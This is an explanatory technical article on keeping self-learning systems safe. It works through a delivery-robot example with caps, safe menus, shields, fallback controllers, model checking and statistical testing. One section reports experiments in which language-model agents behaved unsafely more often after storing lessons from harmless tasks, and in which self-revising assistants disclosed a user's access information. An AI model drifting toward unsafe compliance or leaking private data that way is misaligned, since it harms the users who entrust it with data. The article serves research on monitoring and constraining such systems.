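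Harm also accumulates faster in a fleet. One robot that drifts to the route with 10 collisions per 1,000 trips has a collision about every five days, but if the whole fleet drifts to it, there are ten a day. Lin and colleagues describe a similar spread among language-model agents, where one compromised agent can pass harmful knowledge to others through a shared memory. If the log records which robot supplied each result, engineers can check whether a sudden change across the fleet came from one robot's results.

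### Agents that became less safe after harmless tasks

Recent experiments on language-model agents show that harmless experience alone can make a learning system less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. The models' parameters stayed fixed, but each agent stored written lessons from past tasks and retrieved relevant ones to guide its next task.

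In the main experiment, the agents learned only from benign tasks, 812 on realistic websites and 269 in a simulated household. The researchers then gave them separate harmful tasks, 100 involving a web browser, 657 others on the web and 269 in the household. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks on which each agent behaved unsafely, before and after it gained experience.

| Model | Browser | Other web tasks | Household |
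|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

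Some of the changes are small enough to be partly due to chance, but all 21 went in the same direction. When agents kept adding to their memory during the test period, unsafe behaviour rose early and no model returned to its starting level. The evidence that safety keeps declining is weaker. In a run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B went from about 52% to just over 55%, a difference of roughly 20 tasks.

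Longer prompts do not explain the results. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved lessons with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o behaved unsafely on 38% of browser tasks, compared with 51% with the lessons and 37% at the start. The comparison slightly favours their conclusion, because the extra instructions included constraints that may themselves have made the agents more careful.

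Three annotators examined cases in which a retrieved lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons described how to carry out a task, sometimes with steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, the lesson had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had been safe before only because they had failed to produce a usable plan, so this part of the rise in unsafe behaviour reflects greater competence more than reduced caution.

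Zhao and colleagues also mixed in experience from 50 harmful tasks. Records of successfully completed harmful tasks made the agents even less safe. Records of refusals largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer benign tasks.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The agents could revise their operating instructions, their memory procedures or their tools. Each of the 48 test sequences gave an agent ordinary tasks that encouraged efficiency or completeness, then tasks where the same habits could cause harm. An otherwise identical agent that could not revise itself attempted the same tasks.

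The agents that revised themselves usually completed more of the later tasks, but for every model and every type of revision, some had safety failures that their unchanged counterparts did not. In one case, an agent adopted a useful rule for an earlier task and later disclosed access information that the recipient did not need.

These results show that such failures occur, but not how often they would occur in normal use. Das and colleagues searched for them, rewriting the tasks up to five times while keeping their original purpose, and selected safety tests that the unchanged agent had passed. They also used Kimi K2.5 to judge all three models, including itself.

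### What carries over to a small table of weights

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists four ways self-improving agents become less safe: changes to model parameters, accumulated memories, corrupted tools and degraded workflows. The delivery robot can go wrong in far fewer ways because it learns only a table of weights for a fixed set of policies. That table contains no tools or workflows for the robot to rewrite, and it cannot produce an action that no designer wrote.

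Lessons also spread less easily between situations in a table with separate weights for each one than in a language-model agent, which can apply a written lesson about lighting a candle to a request to burn something dangerous. In such a table, success in an empty corridor does not change the weights for a crowded one. This protection disappears if the designer treats both corridors as one situation, if the recogniser confuses them, or if the system shares evidence between situations through a regression like the one in REX.

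The cause that Zhao and colleagues identified does apply to a table of weights. Benign tasks reward an agent for acting and give it no examples of when it should hold back. If the table includes a policy such as "wait for a person to confirm", that policy delays every delivery in a quiet month and prevents nothing, so its weight falls for the same reason as the weight for stopping at the blind corner. However, the percentages from the language-model experiments don't show how fast or how far the weights would move.

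### Why freezing the weights is not enough

Freezing the weights at their tested values would stop all these mechanisms from changing them during operation. But the collision rate also depends on the robot's surroundings. If a canteen opens beside route one, the collision rate there might rise from 1 to 20 per 1,000 trips. A robot with frozen weights would keep taking that route, although route two, at 10 per 1,000, would now be safer. The actual collision rate would be 20 times the inspectors' figure, even though the weights were still the ones they approved.

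Restoring old weights after a problem has the same limitation. Zhou and colleagues point out that returning to an earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. A speed that was safe on a dry floor with new brakes may be dangerous on a polished floor with worn ones.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested learning methods on simulated robots whose conditions changed abruptly. One robot had to run without exceeding 3.2 metres per second while it repeatedly lost and regained a leg. Violations increased at the start of each new condition, although the speed limit stayed the same. The experiments did not include a frozen controller, but the moments just after a change come closest to one, when the controller has not yet had time to adapt.

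Learning did not reliably solve the problem either. A simulated robot arm had to switch between jobs without tipping over a coffee mug. With one established safe-learning method, violations rose sharply when the arm switched from a job with a tap to one with a button, and again when it later returned to the button job. Learning other jobs had apparently undone some of the safe behaviour it had learned earlier.

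Coursey and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method that subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and limits changes to parameters that mattered under earlier conditions. On the running robot, it reduced violations by 95% compared with a standard learning method that ignored the speed limit, but earned 22% less reward. On the robot arm, it had about a third as many violations as the established safe method, but succeeded in only 14% of its attempts, compared with 85% for the established method. These tests made adaptation easier than it would be in practice, because the methods did not have to detect when conditions had changed.

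Freezing the weights makes it easier to diagnose why results have got worse. Learning cannot be the cause, so engineers can look for a change in the building, the sensors or the hardware. But they have to keep measuring results to notice the decline, and someone has to be ready to change the weights or stop the robot when the frozen weights no longer suit the conditions.

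## Limiting what learned weights can do

Engineers can let a robot learn and still restrict what its weights make it do. Safeguards range from limits on the weights to a trusted controller that does not use them. Stronger safeguards generally require more knowledge of the robot and its surroundings, and they can fail if that knowledge is wrong.

### Floors, caps and rate limits

A floor sets a minimum for a weight, a cap sets a maximum, and a rate limit restricts how much a weight can change in a given time. All three take only a few lines of code and need no model of the robot's surroundings.

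How much a cap helps depends on the choice rule. Suppose a designer caps route two's weight at 0.2. If the robot chooses each route with probability proportional to its weight, it will average at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 collisions per 1,000 trips, compared with 6.4 at the drifted weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the robot always takes the route with the higher weight, the cap stops it from ever setting out by route two, even if an obstacle has blocked route one for months. Under that rule, a cap of 0.6 would let it take route two every time.

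A floor on a learned weight can preserve a precaution. At the blind corner, the weight for stopping gradually fell to 0.27, and the robot hit someone about once in 2,700 passes. With a floor of 0.8, it would drive straight through on at most 20% of passes and hit someone at most once in 10,000 passes.

A rate limit gives engineers time to notice drift, but it only delays the drift if nobody checks the weights. If weights can move by at most 0.01 a day, route one's weight takes at least 40 days to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. With the same limit, the broken scanner that lowered a fleet's shared estimate from 0.95 to 0.12 in one evening could have lowered it only to 0.94. But a robot that meets a permanent obstacle on route one would also keep driving up to it during those 40 days.

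### Safe menus

Weight limits make the robot take a dangerous route less often, but it could still take that route on any given trip. Engineers can rule this out with a safe menu, which lists the policies they consider acceptable in each situation, whatever their weights. The adaptation logic chooses only from that list.

Suppose the engineers accept up to 2 collisions per 1,000 trips. Route one has 1 and meets the limit, but route two has 10 and does not, so the menu of allowed actions for "loaded at A" contains only route one and calling a person. Route two's weight can then rise to 0.99 without any effect, because route two is not on the menu. In KnowLang, a designer could write the menu as conditions.

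Restricting the menu makes the robot less flexible, since it has to call someone whenever route one is blocked. The menu also depends on the engineers' hazard analysis and on correct recognition of the situation. If a new canteen makes route one dangerous, the route stays on the menu until somebody repeats the analysis.

### A safe menu for a web service

In *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts*, Barot and Borkhatariya (2026) tested a safe menu on software that handles failures between web services. Their system, AdaptR4j, tunes Resilience4j, a widely used Java library with three mechanisms. A circuit breaker stops calls to another service when too many of them fail or run slowly, a retry repeats failed calls, and a bulkhead limits the number of simultaneous calls. Teams usually configure these mechanisms once, although the best settings depend on the current fault.

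AdaptR4j treats each complete combination of settings as a policy. Every minute, a contextual bandit, which uses current measurements to estimate each policy's reward, picks one of 30 policies. The reward is

1 − p99/500 − error rate/0.05 − 0.5 × max(0, RAF − 1)

where p99 is the response time in milliseconds that 99% of requests stay under, and RAF measures how much retries multiply the traffic. If p99 exceeds the target of 500 milliseconds, the reward is −2.

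Barot and Borkhatariya ran two services on one laptop with 50 simulated users, for 80 minutes per run, under five patterns of faults. No policy could meet the target under one of these patterns. Under three of the other four, the first version of the learner scored worse than keeping the default settings. While exploring, it kept going back to strict circuit breakers that rejected most traffic. Of the 30 policies, 16 made more than half of all requests fail under at least one pattern.

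This negative result depends partly on the scoring. The original reward had no lower limit, so a minute in which the breaker rejected everything scored about −20. When Barot and Borkhatariya rescored the first version with a lower limit of −2, it beat the default in all four patterns, but in three of them its users still had more failed requests than under the default.

The redesigned version keeps the limit of −2 and adds two safeguards. Its safe menu is limited to the 14 policies whose breaker tolerates a failure rate of at least 45% and counts a call as slow only if it takes more than 500 milliseconds. The learner also suspends any policy for 30 minutes when its recent average reward is more than 1 below the best.

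The table gives the average reward and the percentage of requests that failed or took longer than a second.

| Faults | Default settings | First version | Safe version | UCB1 with safe menu | Best fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | −2.00 (0.1%) | +0.44 (0.3%) | +0.26 (0.1%) | +0.05 (0.8%) | +0.52 (0.0%) |
| Severe | −2.00 (1.0%) | −1.86 (9.4%) | −1.82 (5.8%) | −1.82 (4.0%) | −1.44 (9.4%) |
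| Many errors | −2.00 (32.5%) | −0.85 (31.4%) | −0.32 (9.4%) | −0.53 (14.0%) | +0.25 (2.6%) |
| Alternating delays | −0.84 (0.0%) | −0.76 (8.5%) | −0.45 (2.3%) | −0.60 (0.4%) | −0.76 (0.0%) |

The safe version earned more reward than the default in every row, and more than any fixed policy under alternating delays. With moderate faults, it did worse than the first version. The first version happened to settle on a good policy after trying only five, while the safe version tried all 14. The default had fewer failed requests under severe faults and alternating delays because it waits and retries, so an operator who values completed requests above speed might prefer the default in those conditions.

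The safe menu also helped UCB1, a bandit rule that ignores current measurements. With moderate faults, switching from the full menu to the safe one raised UCB1's average reward from −0.353 to +0.050. The contextual learner's lead over UCB1 was not statistically significant under any pattern. Removing the contextual learner's measurements lowered its reward with moderate faults and raised it with many errors. Barot and Borkhatariya attribute the gain to the safeguards rather than to the contextual learner.

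The evidence for the menu is fairly good, but the evidence against contextual learning is weaker. Each baseline had only one run, so luck could explain part of any difference. The contextual learner scored 0.15 to 0.21 higher than UCB1 in three of the four patterns, and a larger experiment might confirm that lead. The menu rule also came from the same faults used to test it, so it may work less well on other services.

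### How faulty measurements hid the failures

In an earlier version of the experiment, 94.5% of users' requests failed under moderate faults and 97.4% under severe faults. The results had still looked excellent, with average rewards of +0.72 and +0.81 and recorded error rates of about 0.1%.

Two bugs combined to hide this. The menu gave the breakers' failure thresholds as fractions, such as 0.50, but Resilience4j expects percentages, so a breaker meant to open at 50% failures opened at 0.5%. The program also recorded errors and response times only for calls that reached the second service. Calls that a breaker rejected never reached it, so they did not count as errors, and their near-zero durations made the service look fast. The learner therefore preferred the policies that rejected the most traffic.

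A menu of safe options would not have prevented this, because every breaker on it would have been 100 times too strict. Barot and Borkhatariya now measure each request where the user receives the response, compare the results with the load generator's own records, and read the settings back from the library after every change. They also assume that results that look too good come from a bug until they can explain them.

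### Learning with a harm budget

Constrained learning sets a limit on total expected harm. The system looks for the decision rule that maximises

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]  subject to  E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ B

where r is the reward at each step, c is the harm and B is the budget. A common method subtracts λ × c from the reward, raises λ when harm exceeds the budget and lowers it when harm falls below. The designer then chooses an acceptable amount of harm instead of guessing the right penalty.

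With a budget of 2 collisions per 1,000 trips, the delivery robot can take route two on a share x of trips as long as 1 + 9x ≤ 2, or up to 11% of trips. The safe menu excluded route two altogether. But the budget restricts only the average, so the robot could make all of those trips at the busiest time of day. Learning λ from collisions is also unreliable. A robot that averages 2 collisions per 1,000 trips has a 14% chance of having none in its first 1,000, and λ would then fall. Designers can use warning signs that occur more often than collisions, such as passing too close to someone.

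Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, converts the budget into a limit on each action:

limit = g × (B − C)/(T − t)

C is the harm so far, T − t is the number of steps left, and g is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls when traffic is dense or changing. If the learned action's predicted cost exceeds the limit, the system replaces it with a safer one. On four simulated driving tasks with stable and changing traffic, this lowered the average collision rate by about 92%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069.

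The benefit was much smaller in one of the hardest conditions, merging in the most changeable traffic, where the collision rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198. Tomashevskiy compares the method only with an unprotected system, so the results do not show whether an adaptive limit works better than a fixed one. The appendix gives identical standard deviations for collision rates, risk scores and distances, which suggests a reporting error.

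If every action stays within the limit, (B − C)/(T − t) can only stay the same or rise, although Tomashevskiy describes the limit as tightening as the system uses up its budget. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the ratio starts at 0.1. A car that causes no harm for 99 steps could use the whole budget of 10 on the last step, unless g reduces the limit. A designer should therefore also set a fixed maximum for any single action.

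### A shield for the two-route robot

A shield checks each action against a formal safety rule before the robot carries it out. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe TempestPy, a Python library that builds shields. An engineer supplies a Markov decision process containing only the details that affect safety, a rule such as "never hit a person", and the highest acceptable risk. The library then calculates the risk of every action a in every state s:

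risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

Here m(s′) is the robot's lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule from the next state s′. The risk of an action is therefore calculated as if the robot will behave as safely as possible afterwards.

Suppose route two has a narrow passage, and someone is standing in it on 20% of trips. If the robot drives on, it hits them 5% of the time, which gives the usual 10 collisions per 1,000 trips. If it waits for them to leave, it hits them 0.1% of the time. The engineer sets the highest acceptable risk at 0.2%.

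| State | Action | Risk | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded at A | take route one | 0.001 | yes |
| Loaded at A | take route two | 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 | yes |
| In the passage, person ahead | drive on | 0.05 | no |
| In the passage, person ahead | wait | 0.001 | yes |
| In the passage, nobody ahead | drive on | 0 | yes |

The shield allows both routes and only stops the robot from driving on when someone is in the passage. Route two then causes 0.2 collisions per 1,000 trips, and route one still causes 1. If the model is right, the robot averages at most 1 collision per 1,000 trips, whatever its weights.

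Engineers can apply the table in two ways. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the robot chooses, while a post-shield checks the robot's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. If every action is unsafe, TempestPy's pre-shield allows only the least risky ones.

Pranger and Könighofer trained simulated robots to cross a slippery grid beside lava. The shielded robots soon earned high rewards and rarely fell into the lava. An unshielded robot also earned reasonable rewards but fell in throughout training. The library translates such grid worlds into safety models automatically, but engineers must write the model themselves for other systems. It also examines every state individually, so it only works for small models.

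A shield must also look far enough ahead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested a learner that chose between two simulated roads, each 100 steps long. One was safe, and the other gave more reward but was dangerous. Without a shield, the learner took the dangerous road and broke the safety rule in 40.1% of runs. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead reduced this to 0.0%, and the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. Shields that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead made no difference.

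### Small risks that add up

Checking each action separately does not limit the total risk of a trip. If the robot takes ten actions that each have a 0.0015 chance of causing a collision, every action is under the limit of 0.002, but the chance of a collision on that trip is about 0.015.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always keep total risk within a limit and allow every decision rule that meets that limit. Suppose a robot is sent at random into one of two corridors with equal probability, speeding in either corridor always causes a crash, and crashes are allowed on at most half of trips. A robot that speeds in only one corridor meets the limit, but a robot that speeds in both does not. When the robot is about to speed in the left corridor, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the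 right one. The shield must therefore either block some robots that meet the limit or allow some that exceed it.

One solution is a shield that records the robot's history and keeps a list of permitted choices. It adds a choice only if the worst combination of permitted choices would still keep the risk within a set limit. In a simulated drone delivery with a limit of 20%, this shield allowed 54% of the drone's choices and kept the risk at 16%. A shield that permitted only the safest choices allowed 21% of them, and one that checked each choice separately allowed them all, but the risk reached 24%. The history-based shield is slower, at about 700 decisions a second compared with 2,700 for the strictest one, but this is fast enough for most robots.

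### A trusted controller in reserve

In the Simplex arrangement, a trusted controller takes over when the learned one gets into trouble. Engineers have to verify only the trusted controller and the switch, not the learned controller, however complicated it is. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair*, a 2025 paper on liveness-preserving shielding, traces shielding back to this arrangement.

Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, used it on a four-legged robot that learned while walking through a forest. The learned controller controls the robot while it is at least 1.2 metres from any obstacle and its body height is within 15 centimetres of normal. Otherwise, a trusted controller that does not learn takes over until the robot is back within these limits. The learned controller proposes 20 actions a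 second and the trusted one calculates 200, so a replacement is always ready.

The robot completed 19 of 20 trips along a path of stones and packed dirt, with no falls or collisions. Two rival systems completed 10 each, and a third fell or collided on nine of its 20 trips. All three rivals also had safety backups, so a backup alone was not enough. One difference is that Cai and colleagues' robot stores the trusted controller's past actions and blends them into its own as it approaches the limits. However, the team tested each system on only one series of 20 trips.

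A fallback such as braking works only if the robot starts it in time. At speed v, with a reaction time t and deceleration a, a robot needs

vt + v²/(2a)

metres to stop. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, this is 0.6 metres at 1 metre per second but 2.2 metres at 2 metres per second. The delivery robot's scanner reaches only 1.5 metres, so at the higher speed it would detect some obstacles too late to stop.

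Proofs of safety often assume that a safe action is available. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees safety only if the robot starts in a state that its fallback can handle. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes "stuck" states, which are safe in themselves but leave the robot with no action that it knows to be safe. The paper's proof assumes that these states never occur. Tomashevskiy likewise assumes that a safe enough action always exists.

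The shield therefore needs to intervene earlier. The delivery robot can always stop within its scanner's range if it stays below about 1.6 metres per second, so the shield should block any acceleration beyond that speed, even in an empty corridor. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron, 2026) proposes dividing the largest correction a robot's actuators can make in one step by the safety margin it needs, before training begins, and treating a ratio below 2 as a warning. The paper's safety filter worked on one task with a ratio of 1.38 and failed on another with 0.91.

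### Returning to approved weights

Engineers can save a copy of the weights at each approval and restore it if a problem arises. This takes few resources and needs no model of the danger, but a person or a monitor must detect the problem first. For example, an alarm that goes off when route two's weight passes 0.2 could trigger the restore before any collision.

The copy should include the counts and settings used to compute the weights. Engineers should pause learning until they have found the cause of the drift, since the same conditions will probably produce it again.

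AdaptR4j has an automatic version of this safeguard. After three consecutive minutes with rewards below −1, it returns to the policy it has scored highest so far, which engineers may not have approved. With the faulty measurements, that would have been a policy that rejected nearly every request.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) applies a stricter rule to shields that change as a robot learns. A new shield replaces the current one only if it passes a certification test. The same rule would suit weights, because the robot would keep using approved weights while learning new ones in the background.

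### When the shield's model is wrong

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the delivery robot's scanner misses one person in ten in the narrow passage. The shield then lets the robot drive on in those cases, and route two causes 0.2 × (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001) collisions per trip. That is about 1.2 per 1,000 trips, or about six times the rate the shield's table predicts.

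Learning can itself make a model inaccurate. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron fitted a model of simulated four-rotor drones and added a safety margin meant to cover its errors on 95% of steps. The margin covered as few as 3% of steps under the flight policies that learning produced. The training data came from a controller that varied its actions very little, so the model could not separate the effects of the motors from the controller's usual behavior. It had the direction of one motor's effect wrong. Collecting data with more varied actions restored coverage to between 88% and 96%.

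One option is to use a deliberately pessimistic model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that this worked well enough in a driving simulator, but engineers would have to tune the model for each application. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this pessimism by proving that its shield is sound for every model in a set, though engineers still have to choose a set that includes an accurate model of the real world. The method in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair* instead detects when the surroundings violate the shield's assumptions and corrects the specification during operation.

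Brorholt and colleagues estimate the model's probabilities while the robot learns. If the data show only that an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action. The robot then never collects the data that might show the action to be safe. To solve this, they let the learner bypass the shield and pick a random action on 5% of steps. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would be unprotected on those steps, so engineers would have to collect the data another way, such as in an empty building.

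### How blocked actions distort learning

If the robot chooses to drive on through the passage and the shield makes it wait, the safe result should not count as a success for driving on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends learning from the action the robot carried out. A pre-shield avoids this problem when the robot has a short list of policies, because the robot never chooses a blocked one.

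The problem is harder when actions vary continuously, as speeds do. Suppose a shield limits the robot to 1 metre per second near people. It reduces proposals of 1.2 and 3 metres per second to the same speed, so both earn the same reward, and the robot can't learn from that reward to prefer the one that was nearly safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction, which would be ten times larger for the proposal of 3 metres per second than for 1.2.

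In Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's experiments, this distortion stalled 4 of 10 training runs until they added such a penalty. Learning from the executed action did not prevent the stalls. Cai and colleagues also penalise their robot whenever the trusted controller takes over.

These penalties can bring back the problem of the robot that learned to avoid its operator. If the scanner works poorly in a dim basement, the shield will detect fewer people there and make fewer corrections, so the basement route will earn a higher reward. Designers can check for this by comparing the number of corrections on each route with an independent count of close passes, such as one from building cameras.

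## Testing, monitoring and approving a system whose weights change

Inspectors cannot test every set of weights a robot might learn, but engineers can calculate in advance which weights keep the risk acceptable. They can also test the policies those weights apply to and check during operation that the robot and its surroundings still match the calculation's assumptions. Choosing the limits for caps, safe menus and shields requires the same evidence.

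### The two-route robot as a Markov model

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a modelled system is to reach a given state, such as a collision. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers list the system's states, give the probability of each step between them, and write the requirement in a formal language. A program such as PRISM or Storm then computes the answer. Testing samples only some of the system's possible runs, whereas the calculation covers every run the model contains.

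A model of the delivery robot needs only five states. In this model, the robot chooses a route at random, with probability proportional to the route's weight. Let w be the weight of route one and b the share of trips on which an obstacle blocks that route. When the robot meets an obstacle, it turns back and takes route two.

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At A | route one | w |
| At A | route two | 1 − w |
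| Route one | collision | 0.001 |
| Route one | route two, after turning back | 0.999 × b |
| Route one | delivered | 0.999 × (1 − b) |
| Route two | collision | 0.01 |
| Route two | delivered | 0.99 |

In PRISM's language the query is P=? [F "collision"], where F means "eventually". The answer comes from working backwards. From route two, the chance of a collision is 0.01. From route one it is 0.001 + 0.999b × 0.01, since a blocked trip continues by route two. Weighting the two by w and 1 − w gives the chance from A:

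P(collision) = 0.01 − w(0.009 − 0.00999b)

Keeping w and b as symbols in this way is called parametric model checking. If the requirement allows at most 3 collisions per 1,000 trips, the formula rearranges to

w ≥ 0.007/(0.009 − 0.00999b)

| Trips with route one blocked | Smallest acceptable weight for route one | Collisions per 1,000 trips at w = 0.9 | Collisions per 1,000 trips at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
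| 0% | 0.78 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 3.7 | 7.2 |

The original weight of 0.9 is acceptable until obstacles block route one on about 12% of trips. If they block it on more than 20%, no weight is high enough, because even a robot that always sets out by route one ends up on route two too often. The engineers would then have to make route two safer, for instance with the shield for its narrow passage, which would make every weight acceptable.

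The range depends on the choice rule. A robot that always takes the higher-weighted route meets the requirement at any w above 0.5, if b is at most 20%, and fails it at any w below 0.5.

### Putting the learning into the model

The formula treats the weight as fixed, but engineers can make it part of the state. Suppose each blocked trip moves 0.1 from route one to route two, each clear trip moves 0.1 back, and route one's weight never exceeds 0.9. The robot takes the route with the higher weight and stays on route one if the weights tie. So it switches once route one's weight falls to 0.4, and a model checker can compute the average number of trips before the switch.

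The time until the switch depends heavily on how long obstacles stay. If they block route one on one trip in seven, independently each time, the switch takes about 13,000 trips on average. If a blocked route has a 30% chance of clearing before the next trip, and a clear one has a 5% chance of becoming blocked, the route is still blocked on one trip in seven overall. But five blocked trips in a row are much more common, and the switch takes about 91 trips. An engineer who assumed independent obstacles would expect the tested behaviour to last for years, but it would last only days.

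Models of this kind grow quickly with the number of weights. One weight with six possible values is easy to handle, but 20 such weights have more than 3,000 trillion combinations. For larger tables, engineers usually have to check a permitted range of weights and use other means to keep the weights within it.

### Repeating the check during operation

Before release, b is partly a guess, and it can change afterwards. Runtime verification repeats the check with probabilities learned from operation. According to Gerasimou and Zhao, a framework called KAMI introduced Bayesian learning for this purpose. As in success counting, the engineers' first estimate p₀ counts as n₀ imaginary trips. If the robot then finds route one blocked on k of n real trips, the new estimate is

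b = (n₀p₀ + k)/(n₀ + n)

Suppose the engineers start with an estimate of 5%, and the robot finds route one blocked on 15 of 100 trips. If the first estimate counts as 20 trips of data, the new estimate is 13%. The calculated risk at w = 0.9 is 3.1 collisions per 1,000 trips, which breaks the requirement. If the first estimate counts as 200 trips, the new one is 8% and the calculated risk is 2.6, so the robot carries on.

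The full probability distribution is more informative than the average. The chance that b is above the 12% limit for w = 0.9 is about 62% with the weaker starting estimate and about 1% with the stronger one. Engineers should decide before release how large this chance may become, because if the system responds only when the average crosses the limit, the chance will already be about 50%.

Later versions of the method give old observations less influence, detect abrupt changes, or produce intervals instead of single estimates. None of them can quickly learn how often very rare events happen. A robot can learn a good deal about how often obstacles appear from a hundred trips, but almost nothing about whether route one has 1 collision per 1,000 trips or 3.

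### Starting estimates from results that people can observe

Gerasimou and Zhao's method, EPIK, uses how often a robot finishes its job and how long it takes to derive the probabilities of moving between states in a Markov model. People are more likely to know these results than the probabilities, which few could state directly.

One example of EPIK's use involves a fruit-picking robot. Experts know from about 200 earlier missions that the robot succeeds 80% of the time and takes 4.75 seconds on average, but nobody recorded its energy use. EPIK first uses parametric model checking to write success, time and energy as formulas in terms of the unknown step probabilities. An evolutionary search tries many distributions for those probabilities and keeps the ones that best reproduce the known success rate and time. EPIK then puts these distributions into the energy formula to estimate the robot's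 energy use.

The delivery robot is a simpler case. Its trips by route one take 10 minutes when the route is clear and 30 when it is blocked. If these trips average 12 minutes, a manager can calculate the probability b that the route is blocked from 10 + 20b = 12, which gives b = 10%.

If the manager also doesn't know how long a blockage lasts, several answers can fit the same average. An average of 12 minutes could mean that 10% of trips lose 20 minutes or that 20% lose 10 minutes. At w = 0.9, the robot meets the requirement in the first case and breaks it in the second. EPIK therefore returns a set of possible answers, and a cautious engineer would check the requirement against the worst of them.

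In a controlled experiment with one unknown probability, EPIK's average estimates over 30 runs were within 0.004 of the correct values. But Gerasimou and Zhao calculated those values from the same model, so the experiment shows that EPIK inverts the model accurately but doesn't test whether the model describes a real robot. The match to the experts' knowledge was looser with two or three unknowns. It was also poor when the experts' figures contradicted each other, so a poor match is a useful warning that the figures may conflict.

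EPIK runs only before release and supplies the starting estimates for methods like KAMI. Extracting the formulas took up to about eight minutes for the systems in the study, but evaluating them takes milliseconds, so a robot could repeat the check before every trip.

### Random tests and the rule of three

Model checking cannot reveal a bug in the program or a hazard that the model leaves out, so engineers also have to run the system. In *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, Mandrioli and Maggio (2021) point out a difficulty specific to adaptive software, which can behave differently in the same conditions depending on what it has learned.

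They recommend randomly varying every factor that affects performance and that engineers cannot know in advance, and keeping the rest fixed. For the delivery robot, this means varying the obstacles and the number of people nearby, but not its scanner's range. The results will be needlessly pessimistic if engineers vary too many factors, and will not hold in real use if they vary too few.

Such tests give a bound and a confidence level instead of a pass. In one of Mandrioli and Maggio's examples, recovery from a server failure takes less than 42 seconds on average in 97% of cases, with 95% confidence. They obtain such bounds with scenario theory, a tool from control engineering that needs few assumptions about how the conditions vary. In the simplest case, the bound is the worst result among the random runs. For these percentages, 99 runs are enough, because 0.97⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

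The same reasoning applies to tests that end without a failure. If a robot fails on at least 1% of trips, the chance of 300 trips without a failure is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 such trips, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound after n trips without a failure is about 3/n (the rule of three).

Engineers can show with 95% confidence that the robot has at most 3 collisions per 1,000 trips by running 1,000 trips without a collision. But a robot that meets this requirement will often fail the test. At 2.3 collisions per 1,000 trips, it has only about a 10% chance of completing all 1,000 without one. Engineers can instead plan a longer test that allows some collisions, such as about 1,580 trips with at most one or 2,100 with at most two. They must choose the plan before testing starts, because extending a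 test until it passes lowers the real confidence below 95%.

### Why the count restarts

Suppose a robot completes 300 test trips without a failure while choosing between two routes with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The 95% upper bound on its overall failure rate is then about 1%. But about 270 of those trips use route one and 30 use route two, so the upper bound for route two alone is 9.5%. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the robot takes route two on 60% of trips, and the test results are compatible with failures on nearly 6% of all trips. The 1% bound no longer holds, and engineers who want a new bound on the overall rate have to start a new count of test trips under the new weights.

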